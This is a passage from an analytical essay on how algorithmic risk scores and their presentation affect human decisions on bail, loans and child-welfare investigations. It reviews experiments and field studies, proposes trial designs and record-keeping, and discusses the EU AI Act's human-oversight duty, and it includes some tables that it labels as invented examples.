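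As in the laboratory, two separate groups of officers would estimate the risk for the same files, one with the score and one without it. But all the officers should know the programme's usual default rate from the start, which would deal with the main doubt about the laboratory result.

If approvals fell from 85% to 77%, a trial would need about 370 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In practice it would need several times as many, because some officers are stricter than others and the risk estimates contain errors. Researchers would also have to follow the refused applicants to learn whether they found another loan, repaired the house or had to leave it.

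SBA's withdrawal of its business score in March 2026 can't substitute for such a trial, because private lenders make those loans, many can switch to a score of their own, and SBA rewrote the underwriting rules on the same day. SBA's own officers decide on disaster loans, but the agency can reject an application because of the applicant's credit score before an officer has weighed it. A trial there would have to send some of those applications to an officer with the score hidden.

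## What the findings imply for the design of decision support

A court or lender that adopts a risk score has to decide what the score should predict, when staff should see it, how to display it and whether to recommend an action with it. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but most of the tests measure how well people predict. A design that improves predictions could still make people give risk more weight in their decisions.

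### Asking for an estimate before showing the score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), compared five ways of presenting a risk score with presenting none. They recruited 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers for bail and 732 for loans, and each worker predicted outcomes for 40 people. One group saw no score, another saw it as a plain percentage, and a third saw the percentage already filled in on the answer form. Along with the percentage, a fourth group saw which facts had raised or lowered it, and a fifth learned the actual outcome after each prediction. The sixth group made their own estimate before seeing the score and could then revise it.

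The researchers express each result as a gain:

gain = (quality with this presentation − quality with no score) ÷ (quality of the tool − quality with no score)

Prediction quality is one minus the Brier score, as in the 2021 experiment. A gain of 0 means people predicted no better with the tool's score than without it, and a gain of 1 means they matched the tool.

| Presentation | Bail quality | Bail gain | Loan quality | Loan gain |
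|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Own estimate, then score | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Score, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

The filled-in form and the explanation made no significant difference compared with the plain score.

Asking for an estimate first worked best in both settings, but only by about 0.01 in quality. The differences (p = 0.041 for bail and 0.019 for loans) would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of presentations compared, although the agreement between the two settings gives them some support. Even this group did little better than someone who answered 30% every time without reading the files, which would have scored about 0.78 for bail and 0.81 for loans.

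Most of the improvement came before participants saw the score for the case in front of them. Their first estimates already reached 0.772 for bail and 0.799 for loans, about 70% and 75% of the way from the unaided result to their final one. They had apparently learned from the scores on earlier cases. In the loan setting, the first estimates improved sharply after a single case, which suggests that people quickly learned where on the scale to answer. This adds to the doubt about whether the unaided loan estimates in the 2021 experiment reflected what people believed. An agency might get much of this benefit by telling staff how often borrowers default, but the experiment didn't test that.

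Asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the score also seemed to reduce racial differences in how they used it. When participants were simply shown the score, their predictions relative to the tool's were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. When they gave their own estimate first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen report an even larger improvement in the score's influence, but that comparison is unreliable because they measured influence against each person's own first estimate in this group and against other people's average estimate in the other groups.

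The same researchers avoided this design in 2021 for fear of drawing decision-makers' attention to risk, which is a reason to hesitate before using it in court. A judge who must write down "40%" before setting bail may predict slightly better but also detain more of the defendants given that estimate. The 2019 experiment can't show whether detentions would increase, because none of its groups made decisions.

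The child welfare office in Douglas County, Colorado, has tried a similar order. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings where teams decided which of 207 reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, and told them to open it only after their first discussion.

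The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed the team's decision. In both, the team had meant to close the report but took further action after seeing a high score. When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to old records. Showing a score late may protect independent judgment so well that the score hardly matters. But no team saw the score first, so we can't tell from this study how much of the score's limited effect was due to the timing.

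### Explanations and feedback

The explanations in the 2019 experiment were meant to stop people from counting a fact twice, once in the score and again in their own judgment. They didn't improve predictions, but that is a weak reason to leave them out of a court file, because a defence lawyer also needs to know the reasons for a score to challenge it.

Participants who received feedback on each outcome predicted worse than those who saw only the score, and in the bail setting they did no better than people with no score. This seems to be because a single outcome is always yes or no. After one round of feedback, people moved their predictions towards 0% and 100%, and the share of bail predictions that matched the tool fell from 42.9% to an average of 26.4%.

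Judges receive the same kind of feedback, but more slowly and less evenly. They hear about released defendants who are arrested for violent crimes. Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after such cases, without any detectable benefit. Reporting results in batches might work better. A court could tell a judge that 15 of the last 50 people she released with a 30% score missed a court date. Green and Chen didn't test this format, and it would still leave out everyone she detained.

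### Percentages, labels and success rates

There is little evidence on how the wording of risk assessments affects decisions. Samantha Zottola and Kamiya Stewart gave people who work in pretrial courts scenarios that presented the same kind of assessment in different formats. According to a summary by Policy Research Associates, the format made no difference to release decisions. The summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, so the study may have missed a moderate effect. It also reports that participants' decisions matched the assessment less consistently when the defendant was Black. Zottola and Stewart recommend training and regular monitoring, and their results do not support the idea that a new format would increase releases or reduce racial disparities.

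Format can still affect what people understand. The Douglas County screen showed both a score out of 20 and the matching chance of removal from home, but Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers discussed only the score. One caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." Another team treated an 8 as a sign of uncertainty, although children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. The scale ranked children against one another, but staff seem to have read it as a measure of danger.

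Verbal labels have a similar problem. In a study by McPhee and colleagues, court staff took "high risk" to mean anything from 0% to 90%. Tools could instead print the percentage prominently, with the average for comparison, and drop the rank or label. I expect this would improve people's estimates, but it could also draw more attention to risk.

Printing success rates instead of failure rates, as Montana's grid does, might counter that. The success figure could make judges more lenient at the same perceived risk, or it could lower their estimates of the risk. An experiment that measured only release rates couldn't distinguish these two effects. Zottola and Stewart's result is weak evidence against a large effect on decisions.

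### A score alone or a proposed action

An official given only a risk score must decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas a recommendation formally sets that threshold in advance. Albright's Kentucky study found that recommendations changed bail decisions even when judges already knew the risk level.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule behind the recommendations in the Dane County trial. The grid recommended a signature bond if the scores for missing court and for new arrest were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. Some cases automatically received a cash bail recommendation, including those with a violence flag or a serious violent charge. The 21-year-old in the worked example of the Public Safety Assessment scored 4 and 5, so the Dane County rule would have recommended cash bail. Without his unproven pending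 charge, it would have recommended a signature bond.

The researchers then looked for rules that were better than the existing ones, or at least very unlikely to be worse. If they assumed that a new violent arrest did little enough harm, the data supported giving fewer people the violence flag. Otherwise, the safest choice was to keep the existing rule. For the choice between cash bail and a signature bond, the data were too noisy to justify any change. Only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent arrest.

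Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before data can help improve a grid. If a county leaves this decision to the tool's developer or to a committee that keeps no minutes, the trade-off behind a recommendation is as hidden as the one behind a judge's private habits. A grid is easier to challenge if the county publishes it and gives its reasons.

Publishing a recommendation doesn't mean that judges will follow it. Judges in Kentucky and New York often overrode recommendations that were more lenient than they were. Judges in the Utah trial did release more people after seeing recommendations that were mostly lenient, but they saw the score too, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Another trial could do so by randomly assigning some judges to see only the score and others to see both.

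### Predicting what bail would change

A risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without bail. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", which would also estimate what would happen under the alternatives. They sort defendants into four types according to how they would behave with and without cash bail. Here is an invented example with two defendants, A and B, showing how 100 people like each of them would divide:

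| Type | Like A | Like B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: no new arrest either way | 70 | 70 |
| Preventable: arrested only if released without bail | 20 | 0 |
| Backlash: arrested only if the court sets bail | 0 | 0 |
| Hopeless: arrested either way | 10 | 30 |
| **Risk without bail** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Risk with bail** | **10%** | **30%** |

Suppose two defendants, A and B, each have a 30% risk of a new arrest if released without bail, so an ordinary risk score is the same for both. Cash bail would lower A's risk to 10% but leave B's unchanged. Suppose also that a new arrest counts as a loss of 100 units and setting bail as a loss of 10, which covers the harm to the defendant and the expense to the public. Releasing either man without bail has an expected loss of 0.30 × 100 = 30. Setting bail has an expected loss of 10 + 0.10 × 100 = 20 for A and 10 + 0.30 × 100 = 40 for B, so the court should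 set bail for A and release B without it.

The result also depends on how heavily the court weighs needless bail. Imai and colleagues allow for regret, an extra loss when a different decision would also have turned out well. If the court adds 20 units whenever it sets bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, the expected loss from setting bail for A rises by 0.70 × 20 = 14, to 34, and the court should release both men.

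The researchers used the idea to evaluate the Utah decisions, not to build a triage score. Their conclusion about the Public Safety Assessment depended on the harms they assumed. The more harmful they considered cash bail, the more often they rated decisions made with the tool as better than those made without it. This makes sense because judges who saw the assessment set cash bail less often.

Nobody can observe a defendant's type, so researchers have to compare similar defendants who received different decisions and assume that nothing hidden affected both the decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That assumption is fairly plausible in Utah, where the researchers had the same files as the judges. It would be harder to defend in a court where the judge has watched the defendant and heard two lawyers argue.

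A triage score could also penalise poverty. Cash bail can prevent a new arrest simply because the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, so it may look especially effective for people without money. The harm assigned to bail would have to reflect the chance that it leads to jail. I'd also want estimates for conditions such as court reminders, since a tool that compares only release and bail can't identify a cheaper way to get someone to court.

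### What human discretion can catch

Many governments rely on a person to correct an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that call for such oversight, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green concludes from existing research that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who used it.

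The 2019 experiment is some of the evidence for this view. No matter how Green and Chen presented the score, participants couldn't tell how accurate they or the tool had been, and they didn't generally rely on the tool more when it was more accurate. The test was very hard, though, because only the feedback group learned any outcomes, and the tool's measured accuracy varied between participants only because they saw different cases. Still, judges learn outcomes late or not at all, so a court shouldn't expect them to notice that a tool predicts badly.

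Experience in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who decided which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores staff should have seen.

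Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported their judgment. More than half of the underestimated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Staff were also less likely to follow scores that were too high. They were supposed to investigate cases labeled highest-risk unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. They investigated 66% of all cases with that label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake.

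Staff could judge the case without the tool because they had listened to the call, could look up the family's records and had done the job before the tool existed. They needn't have realised that any score was wrong. The laypeople in the experiments, by contrast, knew little beyond the facts that the tool had already used. Discretion is more likely to help when officials have additional information and know how to use it, which fits Angelova and colleagues' finding that a minority of judges beat the algorithm.

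De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a fault in the tool's inputs, and staff could see the correct records elsewhere. A model that gives the wrong weight to correct facts would be harder to catch. Staff also corrected underestimates of risk more consistently than overestimates. For overestimates, a clear difference appeared only among the highest scores. If judges behave the same way, human review will catch more errors that favour release than errors that favour jail.

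In the Douglas County transcripts, caseworkers largely ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. But when an extreme score contradicted their original decision, they still looked for reasons to keep it. People who do this will reject many accurate scores as well as many inaccurate ones. Eiermann and colleagues also mention that in the county's larger trial, staff who had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. They read this as a possible sign of risk aversion, but it could equally mean that the scores raised staff's estimates of the risk in the high-risk cases.

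### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of tools it classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness and AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and disregard or override the output.

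*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for credit and justice tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 is meant mainly to stop people from following a tool too readily. A loan officer could comply with it fully and disagree with half the scores she sees, yet still have become more reluctant to lend at any given level of risk, and an override button wouldn't help her notice the change.

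### Testing before adoption

Green and Chen (2021) recommend testing a tool on laypeople first, then on experts, and only then in the field. Testing on laypeople is cheap. The 2,140 participants in their experiment cost about $6,400 before bonuses, at $3 each. Lay testing is a sensible way to discard a confusing format, but a poor basis for approving or rejecting a tool that experts will use.

The expert stage should use officials from the agency that plans to adopt the tool, and the agency's own closed cases. One group would estimate the risk and another would make the decisions, as in the trial proposed for public loan offices. None of the experiments with judges or court staff used separate groups, so this is the largest gap in the evidence that an agency could fill without affecting a real defendant or borrower.

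A field trial is still necessary because officials may act differently when a mistake could harm someone or end up in the newspapers.

Green would require an agency, before using a tool, to justify it in writing, show that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. This would delay useful tools as well as bad ones. A small county could hardly pay for its own trial, so it would need to rely on evidence from elsewhere, but the different results in Dane County and Utah suggest that such evidence may not apply in a new place.

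### What to record after adoption

An agency could make up for the gaps in ordinary court records by logging a few more things from the start.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Score, recommendation and version of the tool, even when staff don't see them | Compare decisions at the same score |
| Whether and when the official opened the report | Separate following the tool from agreeing by coincidence |
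| Decision, conditions and reason for any override | Tell a dispute about the risk from a dispute about what to do |
| Actual release or detention, or a loan from another lender | Find out what the decision did to the person |
| Missed court dates, new arrests or missed payments | Check the score and the decisions against events |
| Independent risk estimates for a sample of files, made with and without the score | Compare decisions at equal perceived risk |

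The last row takes the most work. Colleagues who aren't deciding the case would have to supply the estimates, so that the deciding official doesn't have to name a percentage. Several people should give an estimate for each file, because individual guesses vary widely.

Suppose an agency does this for 800 bail cases, half with the score shown, and gets these invented results:

| Perceived risk | Score hidden | Score shown |
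|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 36 of 300 detained (12%) | 24 of 200 detained (12%) |
| About 40% | 36 of 100 detained (36%) | 72 of 200 detained (36%) |
| **All cases** | **72 of 400 (18%)** | **96 of 400 (24%)** |

Detention rose by a third, but judges treated a given level of risk exactly as before. The score only led them to place more defendants in the riskier group, so the agency should check whether those higher estimates were accurate. If detention had instead risen from 12% to 18% among defendants with an estimated risk of 20%, the agency would have reason to think that judges had become more cautious, and retraining the model wouldn't address that.

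### When more attention to risk is the aim

A legislature may want judges to pay more attention to risk, perhaps because it thinks they have been releasing dangerous people out of habit or jailing harmless ones because the charge sounds bad. In that case, greater sensitivity to risk would be a success.

I agree with the usual reply that a government should choose such a change openly, for example by passing a law that tells judges to give more weight to missed court dates. Voters can then object, which they can't do if a number printed on a form causes the change without anyone noticing.

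The objection that no legislature chose how much weight to give risk also applies to decisions made without scores. Each judge already sets that weight individually, and judges in the same city differ greatly. Going back to unaided decisions would restore those differences, and there is no particular reason to think the old average weight was correct.

A government that wants to make the choice openly could state how much risk it will accept before refusing a loan or setting bail, publish its reasons, and compare the logged decisions with that limit. It could also fix the total for some programmes, for example by committing to lend a loan programme's whole budget each year. Officers who became more cautious about one applicant would then have to lend to another. Allegheny County in effect had a fixed total. It investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced its tool, probably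 because it didn't have the staff to investigate more, so extra investigations of high-risk families meant fewer of low-risk ones. A court can't commit to filling a fixed number of jail places, because each defendant is entitled to a decision on his own case.
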